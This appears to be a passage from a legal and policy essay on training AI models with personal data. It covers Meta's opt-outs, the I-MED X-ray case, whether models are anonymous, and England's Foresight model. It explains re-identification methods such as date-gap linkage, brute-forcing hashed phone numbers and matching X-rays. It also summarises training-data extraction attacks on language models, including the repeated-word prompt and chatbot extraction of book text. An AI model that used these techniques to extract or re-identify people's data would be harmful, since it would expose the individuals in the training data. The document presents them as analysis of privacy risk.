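*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that Meta issued new terms in October 2026 on using people's data for AI, and that people in the EU and UK can object to certain uses "for now". In Illinois, which has its own law on biometric data, Meta has asked a federal judge to dismiss a proposed class action over training on users' faces. One of its arguments is that the plaintiffs cannot show that their own photos were used, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. In the Cologne case, by contrast, Meta had to show that it needed the data.

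### Objecting before and after training

The law requires people to give grounds when they object, and a company may refuse if it has compelling reasons. Meta accepts objections made without giving reasons. In the balancing test, the EDPB does not count a measure as an extra safeguard if the law already requires it. An unconditional opt-out goes beyond the legal minimum, so it can count, as can a reasonable interval between collecting the data and training on it.

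European users had about six weeks between the announcement and the start of training. Meta notified them by email and in its apps, and the court found the objection form easy enough to use, although the association reported cases in which it had failed. Users could also make all their Facebook posts private with a single setting, or switch their Instagram account to private. The judges recognised that this is a real disadvantage for people who use the networks to be seen. Pesch, though critical of Meta, gives it some credit here. By contrast, many users of X learned only from another user's viral post that the company was training Grok on their posts.

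The opt-out kept the posts of users who objected in time out of the training set, but Meta says on its information page that it may still train on personal data about them that appears in other users' public posts or captions. It also says that it does not use private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. One participant can therefore bring the others' messages into the training data, and Pesch notes that this may happen when a recipient has a voice message transcribed.

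After training, an objection can affect only future models. The person's posts have already helped to set the model's parameters, and a developer cannot find and remove one person's contribution the way it could delete a database row. Meta said at the hearing that it would leave later objectors' data out of its next training run, and the court concluded that the information would gradually fade. The association did not seriously contest this. The information may fade from the chatbot if Meta keeps replacing the model behind it, but it will remain in copies that other people have already downloaded.

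It is hard to say how much personal information a model retains. Pesch lists studies in which researchers extracted training text, including near-verbatim passages and personal contact details, from Llama and other models. She cautions that results for one model or subject do not carry over well to others. A model may also invent things about a real person, and someone without access to the training data can hardly tell these from memorized information. Someone who wants a false statement corrected may therefore be unable to show where it came from.

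### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

The Cologne court decided only whether to stop Meta provisionally. A court in a full trial, or the Irish Commission, could still find that the training broke the law, and by then the model would have been in use for some time. According to the EDPB, the consequences for further use of the model would then depend on whether it still contains personal data and who is running it.

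Suppose a developer unlawfully uses personal data to train a model, the model contains personal data, and the developer runs it itself. If a regulator orders the developer to delete the unlawfully used data, the developer may not keep using that data in the finished product. Without such an order, the regulator has to decide case by case whether the breach in training also makes the later use unlawful. If the developer also relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the earlier breach counts against it in that second balancing test, partly because people are unlikely to expect a product built on data the developer had no right to use.

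If a different company runs the model, the EDPB expects that company to check the source of the training data and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check must be more thorough if the company's own use of the model carries higher risks. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law, but a regulator need not accept that declaration as proof.

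Meta offers many of its models for download, so the lawfulness of its training also matters to the companies that use them. A French insurer that built a customer service tool on Llama in the summer of 2025 would have found one ruling in Meta's favour and none against it, so a modest check would probably have been enough. If the Irish Commission later found a breach, the insurer could no longer say it was unaware of the problem. It would have to justify keeping a model that it had not trained and could not easily correct.

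If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make it unlawful to operate the model. The GDPR applies to any personal data that users then type into it, but the breach does not make that use unlawful either.

A regulator considering whether to order the deletion of a whole model can weigh the risk to people and the gravity of the breach against the technical and financial feasibility of deletion. It may also consider remedies such as retraining. If the model cost a great deal to train and many companies depend on it, feasibility will weigh heavily against deletion. National law may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids using personal data processed in breach of the rules.

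## Australian chest X-rays: when training data and models count as anonymous

Data protection law does not cover data that identifies nobody, so a developer who trains on such data needs no legitimate interest and does not have to offer an opt-out. I-MED, Australia's largest radiology company, made this argument after giving an AI company millions of patients' scans without asking the patients. The Australian privacy commissioner accepted the argument in July 2025. European regulators disagree over whether a trained model can also be anonymous.

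### What I-MED handed over

I-MED runs 250 clinics that carry out more than six million procedures a year. In 2019 it partnered with Harrison.ai, a medical AI start-up, and they set up a joint venture called Annalise.ai. Between April 2020 and January 2022 I-MED gave the venture fewer than 30 million patient studies (complete imaging sessions, each of which may contain several images) and a similar number of diagnostic reports. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, gives these figures in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*. The material included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent.

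One of the venture's products reads chest X-rays in under ten seconds. Its developers trained it on more than 800,000 images, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*. I-MED supplied far more images than that.

The press reported the arrangement on 19 September 2024, and the OAIC started asking questions the next day. Some patients reportedly began to avoid the clinics. I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", but only one Australian in five reads and understands privacy policies, according to the University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*.

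I-MED told the OAIC that it had de-identified everything before sending it. It had separated the patient data from the underlying dataset and run text recognition software over the records. It had hashed patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers, replacing each with a code computed from the original. It had changed dates to random ones within a set number of years, and merged certain fields into large groups so that unusual patients would not stand out. It had blacked out any text inside an image or within 10% of its edge, where scanners often print the patient's details.

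The contract also required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and barred it from re-identifying patients or passing on or publishing the data. If it received personal information by mistake, it had to tell I-MED. Such mistakes did occur, in what the OAIC calls a very small number of instances, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. The OAIC does not give the number, and it counted only the errors that Annalise.ai had noticed. With close to 30 million studies, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 30 patients.

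OAIC staff also looked at samples of the scans and other data and found nothing identifiable. The commissioner, Carly Kind, concluded that the risk of re-identification was low enough, though not zero, and closed the inquiry. She presented the case as an example of good practice, but said she was not endorsing I-MED and could still open an investigation. The OAIC's *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise* adds that the office had not opened one or compelled anyone to produce documents.

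### The duties that fell away

The inquiry focused on three of the Australian Privacy Principles. Principle 6 is Australia's version of purpose limitation. For health information, it requires any second purpose to be directly related to the first, unless the person consents or another exception applies. Principle 5 requires an organisation to notify the person, and Principle 1 requires it to manage personal information openly. Once the commissioner accepted that the scans no longer identified anyone, none of the three applied to the data I-MED had sent or to the training. A patient also would have had no right to access her scan through Annalise.ai, because in law it was no longer information about her.

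The contract filled part of the gap, but only I-MED could enforce it, and I-MED then part-owned the company it would have had to sue. Harrison.ai has since taken full ownership of the venture, according to I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*.

I-MED's precautions look careful for a private company acting on its own judgment, but relying on that judgment was the weakness. The company decided in 2020 that the data fell outside the law, and the regulator first looked at that decision more than two and a half years after the last transfer, because of a news story. Other companies have been wrong about whether their data was anonymous. Italy's regulator fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous, as Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*.

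### The legal test, and who has to pass it

Australian privacy law covers information about a person who is identified or "reasonably identifiable". The OAIC accepts data as de-identified when re-identification is very unlikely in the setting where the data will be used, even if it is technically possible. It considers the cost, difficulty, practicality and likelihood of re-identification.

The GDPR uses different wording for much the same idea. Under its preamble, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time, and current and developing technology. According to the EU's Court of Justice, a method does not count if the risk is insignificant in reality because the law forbids the method or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The reference to legal prohibition favours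 developers, since someone who steals a dataset has already broken the law and may be willing to break it again to identify the people in it.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice settled the related question of whether data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The case arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which never received the information linking the codes to people. Several of them complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own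 institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the decision.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling. Its reasoning, which the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises, gave something to each side:

- The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which could match them to their authors.
- They might not be personal data for Deloitte. For that, Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding, and must also be unable to identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.
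- The SRB should have told people about Deloitte in any case. The duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data, so what matters is whether that organisation can identify the person.

The EDPB intervened in the case to warn that companies could otherwise share, publish and export coded data without restriction. The Court of Justice of the EU answered that if a recipient passes the data to someone who may be able to identify the people, the data counts as personal for that transfer and for whatever the new holder does with it. The case went back to the lower court, and both parties then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*, so nobody decided whether Deloitte could have identified the authors.

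I-MED would probably have done worse under this ruling than it did in Australia. The data might still have been anonymous in Annalise.ai's hands, but I-MED kept the originals. It would therefore have had to tell patients at the time of the scan what sort of company would receive their data, at least for scans taken after it had planned the sharing. The Court explained that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data. A patient who disliked the arrangement could have gone to another clinic.

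The EDPB has since incorporated the ruling into its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. Regulators would therefore have to examine each holder separately, and a company could no longer establish that data is anonymous for everyone by describing what it did to the file. The European Commission has separately proposed rewriting the GDPR's definition of personal data.

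### Finding one patient in a town of 10,000

An example with invented numbers shows why removing names is not enough to make records anonymous. Suppose a town has one postcode and 10,000 residents, 100 of each age, and one resident in ten has a chest X-ray each year. The clinic shares the records without names but with age, postcode and scan date.

Ten 67-year-olds from the town have an X-ray in a given year. The chance that another of them was X-rayed on the same day as a particular patient is about 2.5% (9 in 365), so age, town and date together identify a single record in more than 97% of cases. A neighbour who drove a 67-year-old woman to the clinic on 14 March could look up her diagnosis.

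Now suppose the clinic treats the data roughly as I-MED did, and shifts each date by up to two years in either direction. The neighbour knows the true date, but the woman's record could now show any date in a four-year window. Coarser ages and places widen the search further:

| What the shared record shows | Records that could be hers |
|---|---|
| Age 67, the postcode, the true date | 1 |
| Age 67, the postcode, a shifted date | about 40 |
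| Age 60 to 69, the postcode, a shifted date | about 400 |
| Age 60 to 69, a region of 100,000 people, a shifted date | about 4,000 |

With 4,000 candidates, the neighbour has learned almost nothing. But this protection can fail if the same patient's records remain linked. Hashing a patient number gives the same result every time, which helps a developer follow a disease from one scan to the next. If the clinic also shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same. Suppose the neighbour knows that the woman had scans on 14 March, 2 April and 30 June, with gaps of 19 and 89 days. If every gap up to a year is equally likely, the chance that another patient has the same two is about 1 in 133,000. Even among 4,000 patients with three scans each, she would almost certainly be the only match. The OAIC does not say whether I-MED shifted a patient's dates together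 or separately.

Hashing has a similar weakness. Australian mobile numbers are 04 followed by eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities. Anyone who knows the hashing method can compute the codes for all of them on an ordinary computer and see which one matches. Adding a secret key prevents this, provided the recipient does not have the key. The OAIC says only that I-MED used two hashing techniques. The contract forbade Annalise.ai from trying to reverse the hashing, which matters legally, but it would not bind someone who stole the file.

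The image itself is harder to anonymise, because a person's ribs, heart and collarbones are distinctive. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on a public collection of chest X-rays to judge whether two images showed the same person. It was right in about 95% of cases, even when the patient's lungs had changed between scans. None of the steps the OAIC lists changes the anatomy in the image. To identify a patient this way, an attacker would need a named X-ray of the same person. Few people have one, but hospitals and rival clinics do, so under either legal test, whether the dataset counts as anonymous depends on who might obtain it.

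Written reports are also becoming easier to trace to individuals. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues gave language models anonymised profiles of people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum, and had them find the same people on LinkedIn. The models picked out identifying details, searched for likely candidates and compared the best ones. In the most favourable experiment, they correctly matched 68% of the people, and nine in ten of the matches they made were right. The best older method matched almost nobody at that level of accuracy. Forum users write far more about themselves than a radiologist writes about a patient, so the figure does not carry over to I-MED's reports. But it does show how quickly work that used to take a skilled investigator hours can become easy to automate.

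The EDPB's draft recommends rechecking anonymised data from time to time because re-identification methods improve, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026). The OAIC likewise says that organisations must actively manage the risk. This matters for I-MED's dataset, which the company de-identified with the tools of 2020. But once a regulator has agreed that the data is not personal, people outside the companies have little occasion to ask whether they are managing the risk.

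### Can the model itself be anonymous?

The Australian commissioner did not have to consider Annalise.ai's models, because she had found that their training data was not personal. Most developers, however, train on personal data and then argue that the finished model contains none.

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, a regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to obtain personal data from it about any person in the training data. This covers both extracting the data directly from the model and obtaining it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Some models can never pass this test, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

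The EDPB expects regulators to be stricter with a model that anyone can download than with one that only a company's employees can use, because people can attack a downloadable model in more ways. It also expects them to check whether the developer has tested the model against known attacks. In membership inference, for example, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they had cancer. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks that were tried.

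Annalise.ai's chest X-ray product would probably do better than a chatbot on the second part of the test, because it reports findings about a new patient's scan and does not write free text about old scans. Direct access to its parameters would raise more doubts about whether it passes.

Five months before the EDPB, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection took a much more lenient view, arguing in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model holds no personal data at all. The Commissioner's first argument is about how models process text. A model breaks every sentence into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and learns which tokens tend to follow which. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model records only that "ller" often comes after "Mü", which the Commissioner considers a fact about language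 that does not refer to a woman called Mia. By contrast, an IP address or a vehicle number serves to identify a particular device or car, and through it a person.

The second argument is about effort. The authority accepted that researchers had made some models reproduce training data, but said that this took expertise, time and money, and that checking the results required the original training data. Bypassing a developer's protections might also be illegal in Germany. The authority concluded that such attacks might not be means "reasonably likely to be used".

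If Hamburg's authority is right, the rights of correction and erasure never apply to a language model, and unlawful training never counts against a company that uses the model later. Denmark's authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report. Baden-Württemberg's authority disagrees because a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

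The argument from tokens is weak because it would also apply to an ordinary text file, which identifies Mia Müller only through the order of its letters. If a model can reliably reproduce the tokens in the right order, it holds the information, however it encodes it. The EDPB says more generally that information can relate to a person even when its technical form hides the connection. The argument from effort is better because it can be tested.

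### What researchers have got out of models

One such test already existed when Hamburg published its paper. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which the EDPB cites, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating it and produced passages from its training data, some of which contained real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they checked the output against a very large collection of web text they had gathered themselves. Hamburg's claim that verification requires the original data was therefore already out of date. But the researchers could not choose whose details came out, so the attack was a poor way to find out about a particular person.

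In November 2025 a Munich court ruled on whether a model stores text, in a copyright case that the German music rights society GEMA had brought against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, because simple prompts reproduced them and the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the model only as probabilities spread over its parameters. The ruling contradicts Hamburg's description of how models work, but it does not settle the data protection question, because song lyrics do not have to identify anybody.

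Books have given researchers a convenient way to measure how much a model memorises. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) split books into passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than 50% chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with about 4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. The models had memorised far less of most books tested. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported that memorised text could also be extracted from commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the same novel without its safeguards having to be bypassed, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

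A famous novel appears on the internet many times, in full and in quotations, but an ordinary person's forum post usually appears once. To study this more typical case, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many models of up to a billion parameters and attempted membership inference on them. They measured how often the attack scored a passage from the training data higher than one from outside it. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the attack stayed below 70% in realistic conditions.

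Together, the experiments suggest that a large language model retains little about most people in its training data but a lot about a few. Those few are likely to be people whose details appear on many pages, such as politicians, or private individuals caught up in a widely reported crime. Under the EDPB's test, a developer cannot average over the two groups, because the risk has to be insignificant for every person. On a strict reading, few general-purpose language models would count as anonymous.

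### What the countermeasures achieve, and what they cost

Developers can reduce memorisation by filtering the data, removing duplicates or training with differential privacy.

Filtering before training removes details that software can recognise, such as phone numbers and email addresses, but misses people whom a reader could identify from the context. It can also remove useful information. I-MED groups unusual values to protect very old patients, so a model learns less about them. Filtering a model's output is easier to add later, and OpenAI does this when someone asks for erasure. But the EDPB notes that output filtering may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, so it offers little protection once a developer has published the model for download.

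Removing duplicates from the training data probably reduces memorisation the most for the effort it takes. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that when a passage appears ten times in the training data, a model generates it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appears once. Lee and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. These models were at least as accurate and took less time to train. But removing duplicates does not guarantee protection for a person whose details appear only once, since models sometimes memorise those too. It also does not help when fifty newspapers report the same story about someone in different words.

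Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. The aim is that an observer should hardly be able to tell whether a certain record was there. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, a training procedure M, and any set S of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if

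Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a record can lose, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 0, the record makes no difference, apart from δ. At ε = 2, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the record was in the data by at most e², or about 7.4.

Google used this method, with an ε of 2, to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025. When Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens from a training document, they found no sign that it could reproduce the next 50. But the method lowered the model's quality to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers passages of 1,024 tokens rather than people, so the model can still learn facts about a person that appear in many passages.

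Differential privacy seems to reduce performance much less for medical images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays with and without it. They measured how often a model ranked a scan that showed a given condition above one that did not. With differential privacy, at an ε of just under 8, this fell from about 90% to 87%. That is a small loss for a diagnostic tool, but the formal guarantee is weak, because an ε of 8 allows an attacker's odds to rise almost 3,000-fold in the worst case. In practice, attacks usually achieve far less than that. It would make sense for a company in I-MED's position to treat all of a patient's scans as one record, so that the guarantee covers the patient and not just each image.

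A regulator can check such a claim only if the developer writes down what it did. The EDPB wants to see the developer's risk assessments, the measures taken for each source of data, and reports on who tested the model, when and with what results. If these records do not show that the measures worked, the regulator can treat the failure to prove anonymity as a breach in itself. So a European developer that claims to be outside the GDPR still has to keep much of the paperwork the GDPR would have required.

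## The Foresight model in England: health records used as research

Researchers in England trained a generative model called Foresight on the health records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population, without asking them. The records carried codes instead of names. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats such records as personal data, so the researchers could not safely argue, as I-MED had about its scans, that the records identified nobody. If the training was lawful, it was because it counted as research under a permission that NHS England, the body that runs the health service, had granted for the study of COVID-19. Doctors' organisations said they had not known about the project, and NHS England paused it within a month of its announcement.

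### The model and its data

Foresight predicts the next event in a medical history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. *Foresight* (2022) describes the first version, which used hospital records. Software turned doctors' notes into codes for disorders, drugs, procedures and findings, and the model forecast which codes would come next. Five clinicians tested it on simulated patients. According to *UK AI 2025*, a set of slides by Ellershaw (2025), one of the developers, that version was trained on the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London.

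Researchers at University College London and King's College London built the national version. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that its training data contains more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses, vaccinations and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. That is roughly 175 events per person. The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues), puts the number of patients at 51 million. The data has no clinicians' notes, blood tests or scans, and the team called it "broad but shallow".

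Given a patient's coded history, the model can estimate how likely any outcome in its vocabulary is and when it might occur. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre in the partnership, said the researchers hoped to use it to warn of heart attacks and hospital admissions early enough to prevent some of them. Ellershaw's slides also list simulated clinical trials and forecasts of hospital demand as possible uses. Data on a whole population has a scientific advantage because smaller datasets contain too few people with rare diseases and too few members of minority groups for a model to learn much about them.

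The researchers worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform where approved people can analyse records but cannot take them away. The model has to stay there too. Amazon Web Services and the software firm Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England says neither could see the data, the model or its outputs. These controls are much tighter than any in the earlier cases. Nobody can download Foresight, unlike Llama or DeepSeek's models, so NHS England could still delete it and be fairly sure it was gone.

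### A permission from 2020

During the pandemic the NHS began collecting coded patient records from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) across England, except those of patients who had told their practice not to share them. It could use the records only for COVID-19 purposes. A consortium of researchers gained access under an agreement that covered the effects of COVID-19 on other health conditions and of those conditions on COVID-19. The agreement named sixteen universities as controllers, but not the applicant, the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). An NHS research ethics committee approved the programme as a whole in 2020.

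After that, HDR UK handled new projects itself. Its board considered each proposal, which took about a month on average, and published the title and a plain-English summary of each approved project on a website. Members of the public took part in the reviews. More than 100 projects went through this process, including Foresight, which began in 2023.

NHS England has its own panel for such decisions, the Advisory Group for Data, made up of independent members and NHS staff. Projects that use GP records are also supposed to go to a group representing GPs. The campaign group medConfidential searched the minutes of both groups and found no discussion of Foresight, according to its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). The GPs' group had last looked at the umbrella agreement in July 2021, two years before the project started.

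Whether Foresight was COVID-19 research is debatable. NHS England described its aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", and according to Ellershaw's slides, the data was available for COVID-19 research only. NHS England listed uses beyond COVID-19 on its page as a later step. The team therefore stayed within its permission on paper, but a model that learns to predict 40,000 kinds of event is not a COVID-19 model in any ordinary sense. A purpose limit that works well for a study of one question works poorly for a model that can answer thousands.

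The panel's later decisions give some idea of how Foresight might have fared. In June 2025 it reviewed the last eight projects waiting under the same agreement, all of which wanted the GP data. It supported four, including one on stroke and dementia after COVID-19. A majority of members declined to support the other four, including a simulation of aortic disease, because COVID-19 was not central enough or the purpose was too broad. medConfidential says that most of the eight were rejected, but the NHS England minutes of 12 June show that half were. The panel also asked whether any of the eight would use AI, and advised the controllers to find out what happens to a project's models after the project ends.

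### The doctors object

The researchers announced Foresight on 7 May 2025, with approving quotes from two cabinet ministers. One of them, the technology secretary Peter Kyle, called the data "anonymised". On 15 May, when the model already existed, NHS England told its panel that this use of data was "novel" and that it was still working on the governance of such projects, according to the minutes (NHS England, 2025).

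The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) raised the objections. Their joint IT committee deals with NHS England on patient data. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model, and that it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, as reported in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Kamila Hawthorne, who chairs the college, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs are the controllers of their patients' records and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

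The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England said the project's privacy controls were strict, but agreed to pause while its own data protection officer reviewed the data sharing. It also confirmed that researchers could start no new projects under the agreement, according to the 5 June minutes of its *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025).

medConfidential's complaint followed on 6 July. It argued that HDR UK had in practice acted as a controller by deciding who could use the data, although the agreement did not name it as one and NHS England's register of data uses ruled out sub-licensing. It also disputed that the records were safely coded. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, and they stay linked to everything else in her history, the same weakness as with repeated scan dates.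 The group writes as a campaigner, and it compares HDR UK's conduct with a notorious pandemic procurement scandal, which proves nothing. Its account of the missing reviews is much stronger, because it matches the official minutes and NHS England ended the approval route within weeks.

Little about the case has become public since then. In August 2025 the panel heard an update in a confidential session, according to NHS England (2025). In September someone asked the ICO for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and the regulator withheld part of it, as ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the team has since posted a preprint with no results and that nobody has submitted the project for approval. Before the pause, the researchers had not asked NHS England to clear any outputs for release. The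 report of NHS England's investigation also seems not to be public. If this account is right, outsiders cannot check the results behind the claims that ministers and researchers made for the model in 2025.

The pause was also handled differently from the one in Italy, where a regulator ordered OpenAI to stop and published its reasons. In England a professional body complained, and the organisation that had supplied the data investigated itself.

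### What research status changes, step by step

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Most of the privileges for research are the same in both, though the two laws have begun to diverge since 2025.

The most important privilege is the presumption that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, provided that the researchers have the required safeguards. A patient who told her GP about chest pain in 2019 did not expect to help train a generative model, but under this rule that does not make the reuse incompatible. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argued in 2020 that the presumption is not a general licence and that researchers should still compare the new purpose with the old one. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would settle the question by dropping the comparison for research.

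The presumption did not resolve Foresight's main difficulty, which was that the NHS had collected the GP data and shared it with the consortium on terms that limited its use to COVID-19. Such terms can still apply even when data protection law allows a change of purpose. Companies that scrape the web have usually made no such commitment to the people whose data they collect, so the presumption would remove nearly all of the purpose check on these companies.

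Researchers also need a legal basis and, for health data, an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Universities and NHS bodies normally use their public tasks as the legal basis, while a company would probably use legitimate interest, as Meta did. The research exception does not require consent, but in Britain it applies only if the research is in the public interest.

Writing to 57 million people individually would surely take disproportionate effort, so a public notice is enough. This was the weak point for Foresight, because NHS England's register showed only the umbrella agreement, and patients could find the project on HDR UK's website only if they knew about the site. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has extended the exemption from individual notice to researchers who collected data directly from people and later want to use it for another study. The law firm Stephenson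 Harwood (2026) counts this change among the clearest new elements of the Act.

The right to object is limited as well as the right to erasure. People cannot object where the research is necessary for a task in the public interest, the legal basis public researchers usually rely on. English patients have a separate national opt-out from the use of their records for research and planning. The NHS did not apply it to the pandemic data, and medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for work on the pandemic. If Foresight was not really pandemic research, there is also no justification for ignoring those patients' choice.

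In return, the law requires safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data if it would serve their purpose. British law adds two conditions. The research must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and researchers may not use it to make decisions about individuals in the data, except in medical research that an ethics committee has approved.

The last condition is hard to apply to a model like Foresight. Its training data covers almost everyone in England, so it would have been trained on the records of nearly every patient whose care it might one day guide. The NHS could answer that using the finished model on a ward is care, not research. That seems right, but then the research rules cover only the building of the model, and the hospital would need a separate justification for using it. medConfidential adds that the team had not assessed how it would prove that the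 finished model contains no patient data. Without such proof, the model might never leave the secure environment.

### Who counts as a researcher

All these privileges depend on the word "research", which the GDPR never defines in its articles. Its preamble asks for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The definitions on offer since then differ mainly in what they ask of the researcher's motives:

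| Text | What counts | Must it aim to benefit society? | Must it follow ethical standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR preamble (2016) | Research "in a broad manner", privately funded work included | Not stated | Only where people consent to a whole area of research |
| Opinion of the EDPS (2020) | Work that follows the methods of its field | Yes, and not mainly private interests | Yes, with oversight |
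| UK Act (2025) | Anything that can reasonably be described as scientific | Only for public health studies | Only where people consent to a whole area of research |
| Commission proposal (November 2025) | Work that adds to knowledge or applies it in new ways | Yes, but it may also serve a commercial interest | Yes |

The British definition of research is the loosest. It took effect on 5 February 2026 and covers research "whether carried out as a commercial or non-commercial activity", as Stephenson Harwood quotes it. During the bill's passage, the House of Lords voted to require that research be in the public interest, but the government removed that requirement in the Commons. The rule on sensitive data still includes it, so a company training on hospital records has to show a public interest, while one training on ordinary customer data does not.

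The ICO published its updated guide, *The research, archiving and statistics provisions*, on 18 November 2026. The guide presents the Act mostly as a clarification, which is fair for commercial research because the preamble had always allowed for private funding. The word "reasonably" is now the main limit. The regulator and, in the end, the courts can ask whether a fair-minded person would call the work scientific, but they have no list of features to check it against.

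The EU has come close to adopting a more substantive definition of research. The Commission's version would have required researchers to follow the ethical standards of their field and to aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing. The two EU privacy bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, opposed other parts of the package but supported having a definition. The member states' first compromise text nevertheless took it out of the operative articles. A preamble guides how a law is read but cannot create a duty on its own, so a company that ignored an ethical standard mentioned only there would not breach any specific duty by doing so.

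Until the governments and the Parliament agree on a text, regulators have the existing preamble and the EDPB's draft guidelines, which accept commercial research, as the British Act does.

### Is a company training a commercial model doing research?

Suppose the gardening company from the opening example claims that training its chatbot on members' posts is research. If its engineers were testing a new way to reduce memorisation and published their findings, the claim would succeed under every definition in the table except possibly the EDPS's, which depends on whose interests the work mainly served. If they used a well-known method on the company's own data to release a product by spring, it would be hard to call the work scientific even in Britain. Most commercial training falls somewhere between the two. A large developer runs thousands of experiments while building a model to sell, and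 it could label the whole effort research or only the experiments.

There is a good case for defining "research" broadly. Drug companies pay for a large share of clinical trials, and a rule that disqualified them for seeking a profit would harm patients without protecting anyone's privacy. The risk to a patient depends on who can see her records and what they can do with them, not on who funds the study. Foresight could hardly have reached a national scale without two companies' computing power. Researchers who work across borders also need to know in advance whether they qualify, and they cannot know this if each of the EU's national regulators interprets the term differently. Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework* describes the British changes as meant to ensure that data protection enables innovation rather than hindering it, especially in healthcare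 and technology.

The argument for legal certainty is weaker than it looks, because a vague definition gives a company confidence only until someone challenges it. A developer can easily claim on paper that its work "can reasonably be described as scientific", but a court could reject that description after the developer has spent a great deal on a model. The Commission's definition is longer and more demanding, but a company could at least see from it what evidence to keep.

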